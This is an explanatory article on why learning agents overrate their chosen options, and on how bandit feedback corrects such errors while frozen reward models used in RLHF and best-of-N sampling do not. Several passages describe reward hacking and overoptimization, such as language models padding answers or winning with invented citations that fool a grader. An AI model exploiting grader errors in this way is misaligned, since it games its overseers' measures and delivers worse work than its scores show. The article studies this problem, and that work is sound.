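# Self-correction in learning agents: bandit feedback versus frozen learned proxies

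## Why an agent's own choices bias its evaluation

A learning agent is a computer program that makes a choice, receives a score for it, and uses that score to adjust its later choices. An *option* is anything the agent can choose, such as a treatment for a patient, an answer to a question, or a move in a game. The designers want the agent to choose options with a high *true reward*, meaning options that are good by the designers' own standard. But the agent rarely has access to the true reward, so it relies on estimates that contain errors. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate therefore tends to choose options it overrates.

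Whether the agent discovers that it has overrated an option depends on the feedback it receives. In some learning systems, every choice brings a new measurement of the true reward, so the error shows up soon after the agent starts choosing the option. In others, the score comes from a frozen model trained earlier, so the option keeps its inflated score however often the agent chooses it. The theory of self-correction in learning agents studies this difference. It draws on statistics, decision analysis and the mathematics of gambling, and is relevant to how developers train large language models.

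### A test set that nobody has touched

The usual way to check a machine learning system avoids this problem. Suppose a team trains a classifier to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays. Before training, the team sets aside some labelled X-rays as a test set, and after training it counts how many of them the classifier gets wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the typical gap between the error rate on the test set and the error rate in the wider population shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. Even in the worst case, about 2,500 examples reduce one standard deviation of this gap to one percentage point, and 10,000 reduce two standard deviations to one percentage point.

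This arithmetic holds for a classifier that the team chose without any contact with the test set, because the classifier's mistakes then had no influence on which X-rays went into the test. That condition fails once the team looks at the result, changes the model and tests again on the same X-rays, because the second model depends partly on chance features of that sample. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, compare a team that fixes its *k* models in advance with a team that designs each new model using the earlier scores. In theory, the possible gap between measured and real error grows only with the square root of log *k* for the first team, while the guarantee for the second is exponentially worse in *k*.

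Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than in the worst case. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt notes that researchers put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years. The ranking of image classifiers still carried over from one dataset to the next, though their accuracy figures did not.

An agent uses its estimates to choose an option, so the estimates also determine which of their own errors matter. Suppose an agent has estimates for a hundred options, and ninety-nine are accurate but one is so inflated that it ranks first. The agent will choose the overestimated option, even though its estimates are accurate on average.

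Holding back data for testing helps less with an agent than with a classifier. An agent chooses according to a *policy*, such as a rule that assigns each arriving refugee to a city. Past records show how each refugee fared only in the city where officials sent them. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that analysts therefore cannot simply run a new policy on held-out records, as they would a classifier. Most use a predictive model to fill in the missing outcomes. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from a data-driven policy, all but two did this.

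In a simulated refugee programme where no policy could beat random assignment, the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published work had claimed for real programmes. This does not show that the real gains were zero. Training one model to choose the policy and another to judge it may not remove the bias, because both models can err in the same direction where data are sparse, and optimization steers the policy towards those cases. Where officials assigned people at random in the past, a sounder method is to score the policy only on cases where its choice matches the actual assignment, and reweight those cases to represent the rest. When there are many possible decisions, few cases match and the result is very noisy.

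### One hundred options

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the underlying bias its usual name. The paper considers a decision maker who commissions an analysis of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimated value, but the same bias affects any agent that ranks options by noisy estimates.

Suppose an agent must choose among 100 options whose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, so their average is 0 and about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. The agent has one estimate of each option's reward, equal to the true reward plus an error. The errors also follow a standard normal distribution and are independent of the true rewards, so the estimates are not systematically too high or too low. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate.

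Each estimate is the sum of two independent quantities, each with variance 1, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) lists an expected range of 5.015 for 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest draw averages half that, about 2.51. The average winning estimate is therefore 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average they contribute equally to any one high estimate. Of the chosen option's estimated reward of 3.55, about 1.77 is true reward on average, and the rest is overestimation. If the agent had picked an option at random, the estimate for that option would have been right on average, so the bias comes from using the estimates to choose.

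*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof that works for any unbiased estimates, not only those that follow a bell curve. The proof compares the option the agent picks with the option that is truly best. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, so the pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, while its true reward is no higher. The pick's estimate must therefore exceed its true reward by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. For the best option, this excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and played no part in determining which option is best. The pick's excess therefore averages zero or more.

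The word "curse" is slightly misleading. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer need not be making a bad decision, even though its forecast of the result is too high. In the example, a random choice would earn 0 on average and perfect knowledge would earn 2.51. Choosing the option with the highest estimate earns 1.77, and no other use of the same estimates would do better, but an optimizer that took the estimate at face value would expect 3.55.

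When some estimates are noisier than others, this bias can also lead the agent to choose worse actions. The AI alignment article *Goodhart's Curse*, on Arbital, describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because the noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high.

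Smith and Winkler correct for the bias by combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth, so that noisier high estimates are discounted more. In the 100-option example, this halves every estimate and removes the bias exactly. But somebody has to know that half is the right fraction. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and Arbital adds that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior. This objection is very serious for an agent that chooses among billions of possible answers, most of which nobody has assessed.

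The bias is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because estimation errors are then less likely to determine which option wins. When three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, it is too high by 1.54. If the true values of the three options are instead one standard deviation apart, the bias falls to 0.54, and at three standard deviations it falls to 0.07. These last two figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had put them too low. Errors shared by all options also cause less bias, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which option wins.

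The effect is easy to find in current AI systems. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Their formula for the excess after a single round of selection multiplies the share of the estimates' variance that is noise, the estimates' standard deviation, and the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options. For the 100 options, this gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51 = 1.77, the same as before. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the loops themselves, because they reused the same tasks in every round, as the X-ray team did.

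### Choosing again and again

So far the agent has chosen only once, but in a bandit problem it chooses repeatedly. In the *multi-armed bandit*, a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts and decides which one to play each round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor choosing treatments. After each round, the doctor sees how the patient responded to the treatment given, but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

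The standard measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best option. If the best treatment cures 75% of patients and the doctor keeps prescribing one that cures 50%, the regret after a thousand patients is 250 cures.

Foster and Rakhlin give an example of how an agent can get stuck on the worse of two options. One option always gives a reward of ½. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability ¼, the better option gives 0 on its first trial, and the agent never tries it again.

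That error persists because the agent underrated the better option and so stopped choosing it. Without further trials, the agent gets no new evidence that would raise its estimate. If it had overrated the option, it would have kept choosing it, and the payouts would have lowered the estimate. Repeated choice with accurate feedback therefore tends to correct overestimates but can leave underestimates uncorrected forever, which is why bandit theorists design algorithms that deliberately try options whose reward could still turn out to be high.

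In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees information about each case before choosing, as when the doctor reads a patient's history before prescribing. No single treatment suits everyone, so the agent has to learn a policy that maps histories to treatments. Its regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the reward the best such policy would have earned. A language model answering questions is in the same position. The question is the context, each possible answer is an option, and the model's probability distribution over answers is its policy.

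### Where the score comes from

In a bandit problem, the payout is the true reward plus some noise. Most practical systems must instead use a *proxy*, any score used in place of the true reward. According to Arbital, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a proxy for useful work. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start with a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise, as with the 100 options. They call the resulting shortfall regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's warning about measures that people turn into targets, and argue that it affects every inexact measure. Programmers who pad their code are a worse case because they inflate the measure deliberately.

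The *grader* is whatever issues the score during training. It may be a person who marks answers, a test suite, a proof checker or another neural network. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers typically show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They use these judgments to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose people preferred the more thorough summaries, which also happened to be longer. The reward model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and padding its answers can then raise the language model's score. This can happen even if the reward model is highly accurate on its training data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how optimizing against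 even a highly accurate model can exploit its remaining errors.

In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks each output and issues the reward. The verifier might run the model's code against tests for a coding task, or compare the final number with a stored answer for a mathematics problem.

Suppose the agent with 100 options chooses its favourite, which it scored at 3.55, and receives *fresh feedback*, a new measurement of that option's true reward with a new and independent error. The new measurement averages 1.77, so taking the mean of the two readings halves the overestimate on average. Now suppose instead that the score comes from a *frozen proxy*, which receives no new information about the true reward while the agent optimizes it. Every later reading is then also 3.55. The question is when acting on an overestimate exposes and removes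 it, and when it only exploits it. Many real graders fall somewhere between these cases. Developers may retrain a reward model on new human judgments every few weeks, and a test suite can be exactly right about the behaviour it tests but miss everything else the code does.

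## How optimism and fresh feedback remove overestimates

Fresh feedback shrinks overestimates, but an agent in a bandit problem has to decide which options to measure, and it loses reward whenever it measures a poor one. The standard solution is *optimism*, which means choosing the option whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data so far. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the general method, in which the agent works out which states of the world are consistent with its observations, picks the most favourable one, and takes the action that would be best in it.

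### The UCB1 algorithm

The best-known optimistic algorithm is UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it for options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent first tries every option once. After that, it calculates an index for each option in every round and chooses the option with the highest index. As Cesa-Bianchi's slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* give it, an option's index in round *t* is

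average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the option and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is the *confidence width*, a margin for error that makes it very unlikely that the option's true reward is above its index.

When the agent tries an option, the new reward moves the average and the larger *n* shrinks the width. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the width, apart from the slow growth of ln *t*. When the agent doesn't try an option, its average stays the same and its width slowly grows, so its index rises.

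Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 in 80% of trials and option B does so in only 20%, with 0 otherwise. The agent tries each once and gets the less likely result both times, 0 from A and 1 from B. The table shows one possible run from there. It omits rounds 7 to 9, in which the agent chooses A and receives 1 each time.

| Round | A's average (trials) | A's index | B's average (trials) | B's index | Choice and payout |
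|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 (1) | 1.48 | 1.00 (1) | 2.48 | B pays 0 |
| 4 | 0.00 (1) | 1.67 | 0.50 (2) | 1.68 | B pays 0 |
| 5 | 0.00 (1) | 1.79 | 0.33 (3) | 1.37 | A pays 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 (2) | 1.84 | 0.33 (3) | 1.43 | A pays 1 |
| 10 | 0.83 (6) | 1.71 | 0.33 (3) | 1.57 | A pays 0 |
| 11 | 0.71 (7) | 1.54 | 0.33 (3) | 1.60 | B pays 0 |
| 12 | 0.71 (7) | 1.56 | 0.25 (4) | 1.36 | A |

B starts with an overestimate of 0.8, so the agent favours it. Two more trials cut B's average from 1 to 0.33 and shrink its width, which lowers its index by more than one point. In round 5 the agent switches to A, even though A's average is still 0, because A's value is still uncertain after a single trial. The agent returns to B in round 11, after A has had a bad result and B's index has slowly risen, but B immediately loses its lead again.

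### Why a bad option cannot stay in favour

The argument for optimism starts with the case where every option's true reward lies within one width of its average. The best option's index is then at least as high as its true reward, and the chosen option's index is at least as high as the best option's because the agent chooses the highest index. The chosen option's true reward is at most two widths below its own index, so it is also at most two widths below the best option's true reward.

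Foster and Rakhlin conclude that in each round, either the chosen option is nearly as good as the best and the agent loses little, or its confidence interval is wide. In the second case the agent may lose more, but trying the option narrows the interval. An option's interval can be wide only while it has had few trials, so the number of choices that lead to large losses is limited.

Auer and colleagues turn this into a count. Call the difference between the best option's true reward and a bad option's true reward the *gap*. UCB1 can choose the bad option only if at least one of these holds:

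- the best option's average is so far below its true reward that even its index is too low;
- the bad option's average exceeds its true reward by at least its width;
- the bad option's width is more than half the gap.

If none of them holds, the best option's index is above its true reward, which equals the bad option's true reward plus the gap. The gap is at least twice the bad option's width. One width more than covers any overestimate in the bad option's average, and the other covers the bonus in its index, so the best option has the higher index and the agent chooses it.

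The width √(2 ln *t* / *n*) drops to half the gap once *n* reaches 8 ln *t* / gap². After that many trials, the agent can choose the bad option only if that option's average is too high, or the better option's average too low, by at least its width. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded readings is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the chance of each error at no more than 1/*t*⁴. The number of times the agent has tried each option by round *t* can vary, so the proof adds up the chances for all possible pairs of counts, of which there are at most *t*². With two kinds of error, the total for round *t* is at most 2/*t*². Summed over any number of rounds, this adds at most π²/3, or about 3.3, extra trials on average.

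Over *T* rounds, the expected number of trials of a bad option is therefore at most

8 ln *T* / gap² + 1 + π²/3.

Suppose a doctor treats 10,000 patients with one of two treatments, which cure 60% and 40% of them. The gap is 0.2 and ln 10,000 is 9.21, so the main term of the limit is 8 × 9.21 / 0.04, or about 1,840 patients given the worse treatment. Each of those patients means 0.2 fewer cures on average, which limits the regret to about 370. A doctor who always prescribed the worse treatment would have a regret of 2,000. With a hundred times as many patients, the limit on how many get the worse treatment rises only by half, to about 2,760.

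### Typical runs do better than the bound

The figure of 1,840 is a loose upper limit. Auer and colleagues note that the constant 8 is larger than it needs to be. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a finer analysis that reduces the main term for UCB1 to a quarter of its size, about 460 patients in this example.

*UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives how many trials each option actually gets in a version of UCB1 that uses ln *T* in the width throughout. The agent always tries the option with the highest index, which tends to lower that index, so over a long run the indices stay roughly level. This condition determines the counts, since they must add up to *T*. For the doctor, the indices are level at about 0.644 when 9,690 patients have received the better treatment and 310 the worse one. The expected regret is then about 62, a sixth of the original limit.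 For options A and B, the same calculation gives B about 27 of the first 1,000 rounds and 45 of the first 10,000.

Han and colleagues tested their formula in simulations with two options and 3,000 rounds, averaging 1,000 runs for each size of gap between the options. The average regret closely matched their formula, but it matched the older logarithmic formula only when the gap was large. The older formula predicts more regret as the gap shrinks, even though a doctor choosing between two almost equal treatments can't lose much by picking the wrong one.

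### Overestimates correct themselves, underestimates may not

A greedy learner always chooses the option with the highest average, like the agent that got stuck in Foster and Rakhlin's example. In the run with A and B, it would keep choosing B, whose average would fall towards 0.2. But B has paid out once, so its average would always stay above A's average of 0, and the learner would never try A again. Its estimate of B would become accurate, but it would permanently underestimate A and earn an average of 0.6 less per round than if it chose A.

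Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this asymmetry is general. In their smallest example, an agent tries two options once each, then retries whichever did better, or the first if they tie. Each option returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the first option returns 1 on its first trial, it is always retried, and its expected average drops to 0.75. If it returns 0, it is retried only when the second option has also returned 0, and its expected average then rises to 0.25. Otherwise its average stays at 0. Across all these cases, the expected value of the first option's average is 0.4375, although its true mean reward is 0.5.

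Their theorem covers greedy learners, several upper-confidence algorithms and Thompson sampling, a randomized method. For all of these, the expected average of any given option after a fixed number of rounds is no higher than its true reward. The algorithms differ in whether the error fades. Nie and colleagues simulated three options over 500 rounds with a greedy learner and an upper-confidence algorithm called lil' UCB. The underestimate of the best option quickly shrank to zero with lil' UCB, but levelled off above zero with the greedy learner because it kept choosing a worse option in some runs.

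The theorem covers an option that an analyst names in advance, so it does not apply to the agent's final favourite. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three ways data can influence an estimate. Giving more trials to options that look good pushes their averages down, as Nie and colleagues found. Stopping the experiment when results look good pushes them up, and so does picking the winner at the end. If an agent tries an option that pays half the time and stops at the first payout, the expected average is 0.69 instead of 0.5. For lil' UCB, Shin and colleagues prove that the upward effects outweigh the downward one when the algorithm stops by its own rule and names a winner. Fresh feedback reduces the curse that Smith and Winkler described but does not remove it, so an agent that must report how good its final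 choice is should measure it again.

The width in UCB1 corrects the greedy learner's fault because a neglected option's index keeps rising. Simpler forms of optimism lack this property. One gives every option an inflated starting estimate and then acts greedily, which ensures some early exploration. But as the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* points out, a good option can still get a low estimate by chance in a noisy environment, and the agent may then never explore it further.

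Another fix is to choose at random in a fixed share of rounds. A doctor who picks a treatment at random for 10% of patients will never abandon the better one for good, but those random choices will give 5% of patients the worse treatment however much the doctor learns. Over a million patients, they lose 10,000 cures, compared with an upper limit of about 550 for UCB1. The share of random choices can shrink over time, and in experiments by Auer and colleagues the best-tuned version usually beat the UCB algorithms. Its performance deteriorated rapidly when it was poorly tuned, and good tuning depends on the gap, which the agent doesn't know.

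*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, uses the agent's uncertainty to drive exploration. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's true reward. In every round it draws a random value from each distribution, chooses the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw even when its average is poor. In the run with A and B, suppose the agent begins by treating all success rates as equally likely. After A has paid 0 and B has paid 1, the agent chooses A with probability 1/6. If B then pays 0 twice, the probability of choosing A rises to 2/5. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Thompson sampling achieves essentially the same logarithmic regret as UCB1, although researchers proved this only in 2012.

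Low regret and reliable estimates are in some tension. Han and colleagues show that UCB1 gives each option a predictable number of trials in long runs, so ordinary confidence intervals around the averages become accurate even though the agent chose the data. But in the worst case, UCB1's regret exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with √ln *T*. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) studies nine optimistic algorithms that remove this factor. All nine give options unpredictable numbers of trials, and in simulations their averages did not follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals depend on.

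### Five conditions for self-correction

These results rest on five conditions, and practical systems can fail any of them.

The feedback must measure the true reward, but it can be noisy, because noise averages out. The proof by Auer and colleagues doesn't need independent readings, only that each reading equals the true reward in expectation, whatever came before. A constant error does not average out. Suppose the doctor records a cure whenever a patient feels better the next day, and the treatment that cures 40% of patients gives temporary relief to many others, so the records show 70%. If the records for the other treatment correctly show 60%, UCB1 will settle on the worse treatment. Treating more patients won't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of next-day relief more precise.

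A trial of one option must also give the agent enough information about the others, unless there are few enough options to try each one many times. In the basic bandit problem, a trial gives no information about any other option. Foster and Rakhlin show that the worst-case regret of the best algorithm then grows with the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of rounds. With 10,000 options and 10,000 rounds, UCB1 would spend the entire run trying each option once. An agent with a very large set of options, such as all possible answers to a question, can learn only if a result for one answer also changes its estimates for similar ones.

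The agent needs enough rounds to correct an overestimate. By the formula of Han and colleagues, the doctor with a gap of 0.2 gives the worse treatment to about 29% of the first 100 patients, but to only 3% of the first 10,000. Small gaps take much longer to detect. At a gap of 0.02, the main term of the original bound is a hundred times larger, about 184,000 trials, which is too large to be useful for a run of 10,000 rounds. In such a run, the agent may never find out which option is better, but by definition it loses at most 0.02 per round.

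The world must not change in response to the agent's choices. Change that doesn't depend on those choices is less of a problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payouts in advance, as maliciously as he likes. Any gambler who follows a fixed rule can lose badly, because the owner can predict every move. But a randomized algorithm called Exp3 does nearly as well as the best single machine. With two machines and 10,000 rounds, its expected shortfall is at most about 167. If the owner instead watches the gambler and adjusts the payouts, low regret no longer means that the gambler could not have done much better. Regret compares what the gambler earned with what the best machine paid over the same rounds, but the owner would have set other payouts if the gambler had played that machine throughout.

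Finally, the agent must be able to tolerate any single mistake. Optimistic algorithms correct their overestimates by acting on them, and any algorithm that performs well across all such problems must sometimes try bad options. Pessimism, which favours options with a good plausible worst case, gives up this kind of testing. For the doctor, giving 310 patients the worse treatment means 62 fewer cures, which may be acceptable in exchange for learning which treatment works. The analysis assumes that the agent can lose at most 1 in any round. UCB1 begins by trying every option once, so a lethal treatment would kill a patient before the agent had any evidence against it.

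## What happens when the grader is frozen

During reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes new answers at every training step and shifts towards those that the reward model scores highly. The process resembles a bandit problem, except that the scores depend only on human judgments that developers collected earlier, so scoring new answers adds no information about the true reward.

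*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) classes training with a frozen reward model as offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed body of past data. The paper applies this label even when the training uses answers from the current version of the language model (*on-policy data*), because a reward model scores those answers instead of a person.

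Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point with the data processing inequality, which implies that computation on a dataset can't add information about its source. They prove that under idealized conditions, training through a reward model produces the same policy as fitting the language model directly to the human judgments. In practice, training through a reward model usually works better. Their summarization experiments best support the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model learns the easier skill and new samples then help the language model find summaries that the reward model rates highly. However, new samples can't show that a rating is wrong.

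### Low regret on the wrong score

Suppose each option *a* has a score *s*(*a*) = *r*(*a*) + *e*(*a*), where *r*(*a*) is its true reward and *e*(*a*) is a fixed error. Let *b* be the option with the highest true reward and *c* the option with the highest score. A good bandit algorithm that receives *s* as feedback will choose *c* in nearly every round, so its average regret per round, measured by the score, approaches zero. But each choice of *c* yields *r*(*b*) − *r*(*c*) less true reward than *b* would. If that difference is positive, the true regret after *T* rounds is roughly *T* times the difference.

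Because *s*(*c*) is at least as high as *s*(*b*), the agent's loss per round, *r*(*b*) − *r*(*c*), can't exceed *e*(*c*) − *e*(*b*), the amount by which its favourite's error exceeds the best option's error. Later scores don't make that amount any smaller.

The doctor who counts next-day relief as a cure has this problem, because the records show a 70% cure rate for the treatment that cures 40% of patients, which puts it ahead of the one that cures 60%. Since the better treatment has the lower recorded rate, the UCB1 bound limits the expected number of patients who receive it to about 11,060 in a million. Regret in recorded cures is then at most about 1,100. But about 989,000 patients or more receive the worse treatment, so almost 198,000 fewer people are cured than if everyone had received the better one. An algorithm with lower regret on the records would do more harm, because it would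 settle on the worse treatment sooner.

A cleverer agent could try to allow for errors in the score, but it would need some idea of where they are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that see only a corrupted version of the true reward. It proves that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good situations are bad and the corruption hides the change. The agent sees identical scores in both worlds, so any gain in one is a loss in the other. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. From the scores alone, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

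### More search finds larger errors

The simplest way to optimize against a frozen grader is *best-of-N sampling*. The language model writes *N* answers to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Increasing *N* widens the search without changing the language model.

The expected largest of *N* standard normal errors is about 1.54 for 10 answers, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows roughly like √(2 ln *N*), so each tenfold increase in *N* adds less than the one before. The winning answer usually doesn't have the largest error, because a high true reward also helps an answer win. If true rewards and errors vary equally, as in the example of 100 options, the winner's average overestimate is 1.09 for 10 answers, 1.77 for 100 and 2.29 for 1,000. The winner's average true reward equals its average overestimate, so the user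 still gains from every increase in *N*.

This remains true when the errors are much larger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected true reward rises linearly with the score, with a slope equal to the share of the scores' variance that comes from true reward. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true rewards, on average only a tenth of the winner's score is true reward. More search never lowers the expected true reward, but it raises it slowly, from 0.79 with 100 answers to 1.02 with 1,000.

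### Why the true reward can fall

Suppose instead that a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The other one has a flaw, such as an impressive but invented citation, that inflates its score by a huge and unpredictable amount. If any of the *N* answers has such a flaw, a flawed answer wins, and its true reward is on average no better than a randomly picked answer's. The table compares the winning answer's average true reward under this grader and under one with normal errors.

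| Answers sampled | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 answers, the grader with rare errors is the better of the two, and a test on a few hundred answers could easily miss its flaw. With 10,000 answers, at least one is almost certainly flawed, and the search achieves nothing.

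In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the effect of selecting high-scoring answers depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed and true rewards are not, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. Under some technical conditions, the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true reward and have light enough tails, this average rises without limit, provided that true reward has no upper limit.

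Errors can also grow as answers become less like the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on summaries of 50 to 150 words may be right to score longer ones higher within that range. If optimization then pushes summaries to 500 words, the score keeps rising even though the extra length makes them worse.

Errors that average zero can also do damage if their size depends on the answer's quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a grader scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but misjudges mediocre ones at random, by large amounts in both directions. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with lucky errors, and a wider search will keep missing the excellent ones.

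The true reward can decline even without random errors in the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a geometric cause. At first, an agent can often raise its proxy and its true reward together. Once it reaches the limit of what its environment allows, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up something else, which may be something the designers wanted. Similarly, a writer with a spare hour can improve both the style and the accuracy of a report, but once all the time is allocated, more polishing means less fact-checking. In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

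### KL divergence and the curves of Gao and colleagues

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by how far the policy has moved from its starting point, using *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. If each of those answers has become 2.7 times as likely, the divergence is about 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms.

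For best-of-N sampling, the divergence can be calculated from *N* alone. If *u* is the fraction of possible answers that score below a given one, then *u* has density *N* *u*^(*N*−1) for the winning answer and 1 for a single random answer. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of these densities over winning answers gives ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this formula is an upper bound in general, since some answers may repeat or tie.

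Gao and colleagues used this measure in the experiments that gave *overoptimization* its standard description. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the frozen proxies. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

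- for best-of-N sampling, *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. On the best-of-N curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The α term is consistent with normally distributed errors, since √(2 ln *N*) and *d* grow at almost the same rate. The β term produces the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

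Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach a similar score, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep the policy close to its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early.

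*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. In these methods, the frozen proxy is the set of preferences.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. The main alternative explanation is heavy-tailed errors, which would also make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 10,000 once in every thousand replies raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.02 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 replies, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed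 with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but they don't show that training would find such a policy.

The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of this problem. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using them 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline in the earlier experiments probably occurred because high-error answers also tended to be worse. They couldn't rule out heavy tails, since they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

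### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-N sampling and similar procedures, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the search widens. It can rise and then fall, but it can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the amount of human judgment behind the proxy limits optimization. In its theoretical model, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and carry no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*M*. The achievable gain in true reward therefore grows only like √(ln *M*), however long the optimization continues. Developers who collect more comparisons can allow more KL divergence,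 but only in proportion to ln *M*.

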